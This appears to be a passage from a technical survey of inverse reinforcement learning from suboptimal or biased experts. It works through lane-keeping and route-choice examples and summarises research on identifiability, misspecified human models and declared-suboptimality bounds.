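In the control problem with one state variable, the next error is $x'=x+u$ and each step costs $qx^2+ru^2$. With $q=0.5$ and $r=1$, the true value function is $x^2$ and the optimal gain is 0.5. Suppose the expert knows the cost of each step but believes that the future will cost $1.5x^2$. With $p=1.5$, the earlier formula $K=p/(r+p)$ gives a gain of 0.6.

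Starting from $x=1$, a driver who always uses the gain $K$ pays a total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(q+rK^2)(1-K)^{2t}=\frac{q+rK^2}{1-(1-K)^2}.$$

This comes to 1 at $K=0.5$ and about 1.024 at $K=0.6$, so the planning error makes the expert about 2.4% worse than the best possible driver. The observer, who sees only the gain, uses $q/r=K^2/(1-K)$ and gets 0.9 instead of the true 0.5, overestimating the relative weight on lane error by 80%.

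The mistake cannot be detected from any recording of this expert on this car. An expert who believes the future cost is $\hat p x^2$, for any positive $\hat p$, uses the gain $\hat p/(1+\hat p)$. That gain lies between 0 and 1 and is exactly optimal for $q/r=\hat p^2/(1+\hat p)$. All the optimality conditions therefore hold with zero slack at every recorded action, and more data only make the wrong estimate more precise.

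The harm depends on how the observer uses the estimated cost. A learner that minimises it on the same car ends up with a gain of 0.6 and the same 2.4% loss as the expert. If the steering becomes half as effective, so that $x'=x+0.5u$, the learner's loss rises to 3.4%, which is still small because quadratic costs are flat near their minimum. But an engineer who used the estimate to decide how much effort a reduction in lane error is worth would overvalue the reduction by 80%.

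Watching the same expert on the altered car would show the observer that something in its model is wrong. If the expert still believes the future cost is $1.5x^2$, its new rule is $u\approx-0.545x$, and the observer now calculates $q/r\approx0.41$, which conflicts with the earlier estimate of 0.9. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the expert's preferences changed or its planning was faulty.

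Some methods estimate the value function explicitly, which makes the mechanism easy to see. *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities* (Lee, Choi and Oh) studies continuous-time systems in which effort has a quadratic cost and the control enters the dynamics linearly. The optimal action is then a known matrix times the gradient of the value function. The method fits a value function whose gradient reproduces the expert's actions, then computes the cost of each state from the continuous-time Bellman equation. In the lane-keeping problem, the same two steps would first return the expert's believed value function, $1.5x^2$, and then convert it into a state cost of $0.9x^2$.

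### Trading a cost against a planning error

A choice between two roads shows the same thing without any control theory. The expert underestimates what the left road will cost later.

| Road | Cost now | True later cost | Believed later cost | True total | Believed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The expert takes the left road, which has a regret of 1 relative to the best choice. An observer who knows the true later costs (4 after left, 1 after right) and assumes the expert is optimal infers that $c(\text{left})+4\le c(\text{right})+1$. The observer therefore concludes that the immediate cost of the left road is at least 3 lower than that of the right road, when it is only 2 lower.

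In general, an expert with a believed value function $\hat V$ acts on

$$\hat Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s').$$

The cost and the belief affect behaviour only through this sum, so an observer can infer at most the sum from behaviour. The observer can add any amount to the immediate cost of an action and subtract the same amount from the expert's estimate of what follows without changing the predicted behaviour. For example, the believed total of 3 for the left road might be 1 now and 2 later, or it might equally be $-1$ now and 4 later, for an expert who enjoys the left road and foresees everything correctly.

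This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies as long as the dynamics stay the same. Here the ranking changes even in the problem the observer watched. A learner should go right if it acts for the expert with poor foresight, but left if it acts for the expert who enjoys the left road.

### Why simplicity doesn't separate goals from planning

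Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this trade into a general impossibility argument. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that converts any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the person's policy in every possible situation tries to split it into these two parts.

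Without assumptions about the planner, which maps rewards to policies, an observer cannot infer a person's reward from their behavior. For any policy and any reward, the two are connected by a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy, so every reward is compatible with everything the person does. Observing an optimal expert in many different environments reduces ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but it need not help when the planner is unknown, because a planner can behave differently in each environment.

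Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a lower bound on the learner's worst-case regret, using a result by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the learner picks, some compatible cost gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any cost. Let $c$ be a cost that maximizes the gap between the worst and best policies, and let $M$ be that gap. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is $\rho_c(\pi)-\min\rho_c$ if the true cost is $c$, and $\max\rho_c-\rho_c(\pi)$ if the true cost is $-c$. These two regrets add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more, and the learner can't exclude either cost.

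Results of this sort usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair yields the policy by a trivial step, which is to run the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code then convert the policy into one of three degenerate explanations:

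- the person has no preferences and simply follows this policy;
- the person looks only one step ahead and is rewarded for doing exactly what the policy prescribes;
- the person is penalised for doing what the policy prescribes and always picks the worst immediate option.

Since a short program can build each of these from any compatible pair, all three are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than that. It has to specify how much each bias distorts each decision, including why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day.

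That last step is a qualitative argument, and the whole analysis depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. The reversed-reward case needs much weaker assumptions. If we negate the reward in the sensible pair and make the planner act on the negative of the reward it is given, the behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a competent person from one who wants the reverse of everything and is perfectly incompetent at getting it. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could mix them, using one kind of explanation in half of the states and another in the rest.

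People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The result rules out inferring goals from behaviour alone, but doesn't establish how few assumptions would be enough.

### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption about the planner is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The expert knows the correct Q-function but chooses at random, with better actions exponentially more likely:

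$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-\beta Q^*_c(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\beta Q^*_c(s,b)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the expert is. At $\beta=0$ the expert chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches optimality. At the fork, with true totals of 5 on the right and 4 on the left, an expert with $\beta=1$ takes the right-hand branch 73% of the time. The observer expects some trips to the left and doesn't have to explain each one by inferring a preference for the left.

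This works when mistakes are independent and average out, but fails when the same mistake recurs. An expert who believes the total costs are 3 for left and 4 for right goes left 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the expert's foresight is correct concludes that left's total cost is lower by 1, and so its immediate cost is lower by 4, twice the true difference. Repetition also makes the observer more confident. One trip to the left favours the hypothesis that left's total cost is lower by 1 over the hypothesis that right's is by a factor of $e\approx2.7$, and ten trips in a row favour it by a factor of about 22,000.

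Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* exactly when an observer can wrongly assume noisy rationality and still infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. With unlimited data and an expert who takes every action at least occasionally, this is guaranteed if and only if the actions the expert takes most often in each state are the optimal ones. The noise can otherwise take any form. The guarantee fails, for example, for an expert who usually goes left when right is better.

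Getting the entire ranking of policies right is harder, because the expert must follow the exponential formula exactly. Only $\beta$ may be wrong, and a wrong $\beta$ just rescales the cost. Skalse and Abate prove that the assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any departure. A third standard model, in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, falls between the other two in robustness.

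### Adding assumptions about the expert

If noise doesn't describe the expert's errors well, the observer can try to model the specific biases that cause them. Skalse and Abate (2024) survey several biases that researchers have modelled in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Evans and colleagues infer the preferences of people who discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them inconsistent over time. Singh and colleagues allow for attitudes to risk, and Reddy and colleagues learn the expert's false beliefs about the system's dynamics.

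In the lane-keeping problem, an observer who knows that the expert overestimates future costs by 50% can correct for the error. The gain of 0.6 implies that the expert believes the value is $1.5x^2$, so the true value is $x^2$ and the observer recovers the correct ratio of 0.5.

A known bias can even help an observer infer a person's rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), give the example of a person near a hole who could pursue either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets the observer identify it, but only if the observer knows the person is an optimist.

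If the bias isn't known in advance, the observer might learn the expert's planner from tasks with known goals and then apply it to tasks with unknown goals. Suppose the expert used a gain of 0.6 on a task with a known ratio $q/r=0.5$, from which the observer learned that the expert overestimates future costs by half. On a new task with an unknown ratio, the same expert uses a gain of 0.75. Assuming the expert is optimal gives $q/r=2.25$. The gain in fact reflects a believed value of $3x^2$, and correcting for the bias gives a true value of $2x^2$ and a ratio of about 1.33.

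The correction is valid only if the expert makes the same proportional error on both tasks, and observing the new task can't establish that. Shah and colleagues tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a flexible planner that can start from noisy rationality and adapt to a systematically biased person. They concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

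A third option is to use information from outside the demonstrations. In Lee and colleagues' method, someone labels certain demonstrations as bad, and the method looks for a value function that reproduces the good actions while keeping a set distance from the bad ones. On a simulated pendulum, replacing 5% or 10% of the data with labelled bad examples let the method reach the expert's performance with less data than a method that used only good examples. However, the bad examples were optimal actions with the sign reversed, which are much easier for a labeller to recognise as mistakes than a gain of 0.6 would be.

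An observer can also get information beyond the expert's actions by examining how the expert chooses them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win the money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. Different programs would produce the call in these two cases, so an observer who could read Alice's program could tell which explanation is right. If Alice is human, the observer would first have to know what each part of her brain represents.

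There is also a less ambitious option, which is to declare how large the expert's error could be without explaining it.

### How accurate the model of the expert must be

All of these models will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred cost. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one positive and one negative result. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that the observer infers by maximum likelihood.

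Their negative result applies whenever actions are continuous. For any assumed model, dataset and tolerance, however small, there is an expert whose action probabilities stay within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward. Each recorded action is the one this expert was most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest value possible.

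In an example with a single decision, the action $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and earns the reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so a high $\theta$ favours actions near 1 and a low $\theta$ favours actions near 0. The expert is noisily rational, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, the expert is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval around $a=1$. The interval is so narrow that this barely changes the overall probabilities. But if the dataset consists of the single action $a=1$, the observer infers $\theta\approx1$ when the truth may be $\theta\approx0$.

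Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the expert's quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions in the dataset. Those actions are also unrepresentative, because a larger sample from the same expert would mostly contain other actions.

The positive result averages over datasets and requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant $k>0$. Then

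$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, both at the true reward. With unlimited data the proof takes two steps. Maximum likelihood picks the $\tilde\theta$ whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the expert's behaviour, and this can't be less than zero. Moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ therefore raises the average loss by at most the divergence on the right. But strong concavity means that the move raises the loss by at least $\tfrac k2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

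The concavity condition excludes actions that become less attractive as a parameter grows and then more attractive again. Ordinary problems can violate it. For example, Hong and colleagues construct a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence for two specific biases, false beliefs about the dynamics and excessive discounting, in proportion to the size of each. The constants are large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a total error of 0.01 in the believed transition probabilities gives a bound of 10, whereas the divergence between always taking one of five actions and choosing among them uniformly is only 1.6. The error therefore vanishes as the bias does, but the bounds guarantee little for biases of realistic size.

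The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, experts either underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, experts misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning. In each case the reward error shrank along with the divergence. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model moved from a near-optimal player towards this policy. In all these tests the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little chance of mistaking a planning error for a preference.

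Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion when the reward can be any function. They consider the distance between parameters a poor measure of error, because doubling a reward moves it far away without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead removes shaping terms and scale before measuring the distance, which then runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for rewards that rank them in reverse. By this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in the observed policy.

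This happens because an expert can be nearly indifferent between options. Suppose two options differ in cost by 0.001. A noisily rational expert with $\beta=1$ picks the lower-cost one 50.025% of the time. An expert with the costs reversed picks that same option 49.975% of the time, a difference of one choice in two thousand, although the two experts have opposite preferences. If the scale of the cost is meaningful, a learner that confuses the two experts loses only 0.001. Skalse and Abate's measure discards scale, so the same mistake counts as the largest possible error.

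Their result on discounting is harder to dismiss. If the observer's discount factor differs from the expert's by any amount at all, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the truth. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes $\gamma_1$, while the correct factor is $\gamma$. The observer cannot detect a shaping term built with $\gamma_1$, but at the correct factor part of the term remains:

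$$\varphi(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(s')=\big[\varphi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(s')\big]+(\gamma-\gamma_1)\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(s').$$

The bracket is harmless, but the last term is an actual cost for entering certain states. With $\gamma=0.90$, $\gamma_1=0.89$ and $\varphi=1000$ in one state, it adds 10 to the cost of every entry into that state, which would be far larger than true costs between 0 and 1. Slightly wrong transition probabilities leave a similar remainder.

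The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, because the disasters can occur only when the set of candidate costs is wide enough to contain them. An observer who allows only costs between 0 and 1 excludes a $\varphi$ of 1000, and one who estimates only the position of a landing pad excludes shaping altogether. Restricting the candidates may therefore protect the observer more than refining the model of the expert. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this option but note that the restricted set must still contain the true cost.

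### Experts and learners who see different features

That requirement fails when the expert cares about something the learner cannot see. On the route menu, B is the optimal choice for a driver who weighs minutes and hazard equally. An observer who records only the minutes sees the driver choose three minutes over one and would probably mistake this for an error, because the observer's list of features omits hazard.

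Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this mismatch. The true reward is a weighted sum of features with a weight vector $w^*$ of length 1. The learner sees the features only through a matrix $A$, which may delete some of them or merge several into one. The teaching risk is

$$\tau(A)=\max_{Av=0,\ \|v\|\le1}\ w^*\!\cdot v,$$

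the length of the part of $w^*$ that lies in directions the learner can't see. It is 0 when the learner sees everything relevant and 1 when it sees nothing relevant. For the driver who weighs minutes and hazard equally, hiding the hazard gives a teaching risk of about 0.71.

A learner can still try to match the expert's discounted feature totals $f(\pi_E)$, as Abbeel and Ng proposed. If the totals it sees are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then

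$$|w^*\!\cdot f(\pi_L)-w^*\!\cdot f(\pi_E)|<\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\tau(A)\,D,$$

where $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy, $D$ is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches the directions that it doesn't erase. Better imitation shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so with a high teaching risk a perfect imitator can still perform badly.

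An optimal demonstration can leave the learner with a worse worst case than a suboptimal one. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards proportional to $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$, and a learner that can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is 1. An optimal expert goes straight to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. To this learner, a policy that goes straight to the left-hand end looks the same, and it is the worst match the learner could pick. If the expert instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the only other deterministic policy that looks the same alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is much less harmful.

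The mismatch can also make an optimal expert look suboptimal. Haug and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the set of achievable feature totals, this happens for every reward the learner can express whenever the teaching risk is positive. If the risk is small, the apparent shortfall is small for at least one such reward. Failing to find a candidate cost that explains the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the expert made a mistake, because a missing feature would produce the same result.

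Haug and colleagues propose teaching the learner features as well as behaviour, for example by adding a sensor to its car. Their algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. In simulated grid worlds with 100 true features, it clearly outperformed adding features at random. It did almost as well as a method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature, which took far longer. The learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, and it was often good even at fairly high risk, so the bound is pessimistic. The teacher has to know $w^*$ to compute the risk, so the method suits an expert who can state the true reward but can't transfer it to the learner directly. It doesn't help an observer who is still trying to find out what the expert wants.

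## Stating how suboptimal the expert may be

An observer can assume that the expert's regret against the best possible policy, under the true cost, is at most $\varepsilon$, the declared suboptimality, rather than assuming that the expert is optimal. The expert's mistakes may come from noise, short-sightedness or a wrong value function, as long as the total regret they cause is at most $\varepsilon$.

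### From an equality to an inequality

For an optimal expert, no action anywhere has negative slack and the expert's average slack is zero. Declaring $\varepsilon$ relaxes only the condition on the average:

$$\delta(s,a)\ge0\ \text{ for all }s,a,\qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)\le\varepsilon.$$

The sum equals $\rho_c(\pi_E)-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)v(s)$, which is the expert's cost minus a lower bound on the cost of every policy. The sum is therefore at least the expert's regret, and it equals the regret when $v$ is the optimal value function. So a suitable $v$ exists exactly when the expert's regret under $c$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The constraints still contain no products of $c$ and $v$, and the feasible cost set stays convex.

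Suppose the driver on the route menu has $w=0.3$ and takes B. Route B costs 3 and route C costs 2.5, so the driver's regret is 0.5. An observer who assumes optimality concludes that $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes the true value. Allowing a regret of up to $\varepsilon=0.5$ changes the conditions to $3\le(6-5w)+0.5$ and $3\le(1+5w)+0.5$, which give $0.3\le w\le0.7$. This set contains the true value, but it is twice as wide and includes some values of $w$ for which A is the best route and others for which C is.

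Even a small $\varepsilon$ can leave a wide set of feasible costs, because quite different costs can make the same behaviour nearly optimal. The lane-keeping expert with a gain of 0.6 was about 0.024 worse than the best driver, starting from $x=1$ with $q=0.5$ and $r=1$. If the observer fixes $r=1$ and sets $\varepsilon$ to exactly that regret, every $q$ from 0.5 to about 1.45 is feasible.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, relaxed the condition in this way for a single expert. They wanted to admit costs that make the expert nearly optimal. They also wanted to allow for sampling errors in the estimates of the expert's behaviour and of the dynamics, because with these errors even the true cost may not satisfy an exact equality.

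### Combining several imperfect experts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set of feasible costs by combining experts, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each expert $k$ has an occupancy measure $\mu_k$ and a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on suboptimality, and a cost is feasible only if it respects every bound. The lowest achievable cost is the same whoever is acting, so all the experts share one value function $v$, and each new expert adds just one inequality to the programme.

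Adding an expert never enlarges the set of remaining costs. It shrinks the set exactly when at least one of those costs would give the new expert a regret above the declared bound. On the route menu, the driver who took B left $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose a second driver with the same preferences takes C. Within that range, C's regret is largest at $w=0.7$, where C costs 4.5 and A costs 2.5, so any declared bound below 2 rules out some values of $w$. A bound of 0.5 narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.5.

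Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. If earlier experts visited $Z$ different state-action pairs, and the new expert spends a share $\alpha$ of its discounted time on other pairs, then a bound below $\alpha/Z$ is enough to shrink the set. The proof uses a reward that is equal on all the visited pairs and zero elsewhere. Every earlier expert is optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by $\alpha/Z$.

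To measure how much the experts reveal, Kim and colleagues take the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ and ask for its largest regret under any cost left in the set. If this gap is zero, $\pi^*$ is optimal under every remaining cost. Their first recovery theorem bounds the gap by

$$\min_{\mu,\,\varepsilon}\ \big\{\|\mu-\mu_{\pi^*}\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are averages of the experts' occupancy measures and bounds, using the same weights for both. The regret of such a mixture is at most the averaged bound. Moving from the mixture to $\pi^*$ then changes the total by at most the distance between the two occupancy measures, because each reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem is useful when some expert behaves almost optimally. Otherwise the distance is usually large.

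The other recovery theorem doesn't need a near-optimal expert. Suppose the true $w$ is 0.5, so the best route is B, with a cost of 3. One driver takes A and another takes C, and each incurs a cost of 3.5. If the observer declares a bound of 0.5 for both, the choice of A implies $w\ge0.5$ and the choice of C implies $w\le0.5$. The observer learns $w$ exactly and can conclude that B is best, although nobody took it. Observing an optimal driver on B would only have narrowed $w$ to the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

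With a looser bound of 1 for each driver, $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which is exactly the range in which B is optimal, so the gap is still zero. With bounds of 1.5, $w$ can range from 0.35 to 0.65, and B has a regret of up to 0.25.

The general theorem requires the experts' bounds to rule out every badly wrong cost. Let $\tilde c$ be any cost under which $\pi^*$ has a regret above $\eta$. There must be an expert $k$ and another cost $c'$, under which $\pi^*$ is optimal, with two properties:

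- under $c'$, expert $k$'s regret is between $\varepsilon_k-\eta$ and $\varepsilon_k$, so its bound is almost used up;
- expert $k$ compares worse with $\pi^*$ under $\tilde c$ than under $c'$.

Then $\tilde c$ breaks expert $k$'s bound, because the expert's regret under $\tilde c$ is

$$\big[\rho_{\tilde c}(\pi^*)-\min_\pi\rho_{\tilde c}(\pi)\big]+\big[\rho_{\tilde c}(\pi_k)-\rho_{\tilde c}(\pi^*)\big]\ >\ \eta+(\varepsilon_k-\eta)=\varepsilon_k.$$

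If this holds for every such $\tilde c$, the gap is at most $\eta$. In the example with bounds of 1, the cost with $w=0.7$ fails because the driver on C had already reached the limit at $w=0.6$. Kim and colleagues prove that finitely many experts can be enough for any positive $\eta$, but they don't give the number. The bounds matter as much as the number of experts, since a bad driver with a very loose bound doesn't rule out any costs.

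Methods that fit one reward to all the data can fail where these bounds succeed. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a bonus for random behaviour, picks the reward that makes the experts' choices most likely. Kim and colleagues construct a choice between two actions in which one expert nearly always takes the better action and many others always take the worse one. With enough bad experts, the most likely reward favours the worse action. The bad experts' declared bound of 1, however, is so loose that it excludes no cost, so the good expert's tight bound determines the result. The construction fixes each expert's assumed randomness in advance, as a function of the declared bound. A version of the maximum-entropy method that treated the bad experts as almost completely random would take many more of them to mislead.

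### Picking one cost from the set

A constant cost remains feasible no matter how many experts contribute, provided the class of costs includes one. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing a constant by picking the feasible reward with the largest gap between the experts' average performance and that of a poor baseline, such as a policy that acts at random.

They also suggest requiring a positive slack on every state-action pair that no expert visited. This discourages rewards that make untried behaviour look good, but sometimes the untried behaviour is best. In the example with one driver on A and one on C, both with bounds of 0.5, this requirement would leave no feasible cost.

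### Tests in a grid world and on a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with one goal cell and 20 portals, each leading from an entrance cell to an exit cell. The optimal policy takes the right action at every entrance. In one experiment, each expert knew a single portal and otherwise acted as if there were none, so adding experts increased coverage but not quality. In another, expert $k$ knew the first $k$ portals, so the twentieth expert was optimal. The learner saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each expert. The score is the regret of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

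| Experts | Method | Score with 1 expert | Score with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Declared suboptimality | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Expert $k$ knows $k$ portals | Declared suboptimality | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Expert $k$ knows $k$ portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The results for experts who each know one portal are more striking, because no expert was close to optimal and the maximum-entropy method barely improved with more data. However, the score doesn't directly measure how well a learner would perform. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero, so a low score is meaningful only because the selection rule favours rewards that separate the experts from the baseline. The declared bound was 0.1 for every expert, regardless of skill, and the maximum-entropy method also treated all experts as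 equally reliable. The comparison therefore leaves out methods that estimate each expert's reliability from the data.

The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required a chain of one to five calls to a set of five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated experts used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score answers, replacing the hard constraints with penalties for violating them. They then measured how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The average win rate was 0.702, against 0.323 for maximum entropy. Giving every answer the same score would yield 0.5.

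The win rate was already 0.637 with one expert and rose to 0.752 with five, so combining experts accounts for only part of the lead. The method also had a baseline answer with the placeholder in every call, which directly showed that the placeholder was bad. Real experts rarely mark their mistakes so clearly. The test measured only whether the model could rank prepared answers, and Kim and colleagues didn't train a model to produce answers using the learned scores.

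### Adding flawed experts to an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied an easier case, in which one expert is optimal and the observer knows a bound on how much worse each of the others is. Their example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and young talents. The optimal expert shows which actions are best but not how bad the alternatives are. A suboptimal expert who takes an alternative and still does fairly well shows that it can't be very bad.

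On the route menu, an optimal driver on B leaves $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A second driver who takes A and is at most 0.5 worse raises the lower end to 0.5. For longer tasks, let $\xi_k$ be the bound for expert $k$, which must hold from every starting state. Poiani and colleagues show that the slack of an action $a$ that the optimal expert never takes satisfies

$$\delta(s,a)\le\frac{\xi_k}{N_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)},$$

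where $N_k(s)$ is the discounted number of times expert $k$ visits $s$, for any starting state. If the expert always takes $a$ in $s$, starting there gives $N_k(s)\ge1$, so the slack is at most $\xi_k$. Without the second expert, it could be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. The extra expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the optimal one or if its bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more.

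Poiani and colleagues' bound must hold in every state, so it is stricter than Kim and colleagues' bound, which averages over the starting states. A driver who drives very badly on one rare kind of road could still satisfy the average bound. Kim and colleagues also scale total cost by $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ their regret of 0.1 corresponds to a discounted total of 1 in Poiani and colleagues' units.

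### A prior guess in place of a fixed bound

Junca and Leiva don't declare a bound. They start from a prior guess $\hat c$ at the cost and minimise

$$\alpha\,\|c-\hat c\|_2^2+\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)\quad\text{subject to }\delta(s,a)\ge0\text{ for all }s,a.$$

At the minimum, the second term is the expert's regret under $c$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how far the observer trusts the guess over the expert, so a small $\alpha$ favours costs that make the expert nearly optimal and a large $\alpha$ keeps the cost close to the guess. The problem is convex, and each $\alpha$ in effect selects some $\varepsilon$. On the route menu, suppose the driver takes B, the guess is $w=0.3$, and we measure distance by the squared difference in $w$. With $\alpha=50$ the solution is $w=0.35$, where the driver's regret is 0.25. Declaring $\varepsilon=0.25$ and choosing the feasible $w$ closest to the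 guess gives the same answer.

When the expert is suboptimal, the exact conditions exclude the true cost, which is a better reason for the change than the one Junca and Leiva give. They argue that no cost can meet the conditions, but this is too strong. Their own class of costs contains zero, which makes every policy optimal, and the lane-keeping expert was exactly optimal for a wrong cost.

They tested the effect of $\alpha$ on a shop that holds up to 15 units of stock and faces random demand averaging 10 units. The true order cost was 3 per unit, the holding cost 0.5 and the selling price 15. The suboptimal expert acted as if the order cost were 5 and the holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.5, the learned cost moved towards the true one. The learned policy outperformed the expert throughout and changed little with $\alpha$.

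The prior guess in this test was the true cost, so a stronger pull towards it was bound to improve the learned cost. A single run with a wrong guess is more informative. With $\alpha=0.1$ and guesses of 4 for the order cost, 2 for the holding cost and 14 for the price, Junca and Leiva recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The learned holding cost was further from the truth than the guess, but the learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

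In a grid world with a suboptimal expert, Junca and Leiva used a guess that marked only half of the obstacles and half of the goals. Moderate values of $\alpha$ gave a clearer map of the main obstacles, while large values suppressed obstacles missing from the guess. They leave open how to choose $\alpha$.

### Rankings as an alternative

Someone who can't say how far an expert is from optimal may still be able to say which of two demonstrations is better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns from such rankings. It trains a neural network to assign higher total reward to the higher-ranked demonstration, then optimises a policy for that reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, the learner often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.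 In the robot experiments, the rankings came from the true scores.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate the ranking automatically, so no one has to supply it. Their method, D-REX, clones the expert, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone, and assumes that more noise means worse performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in more complex tasks.

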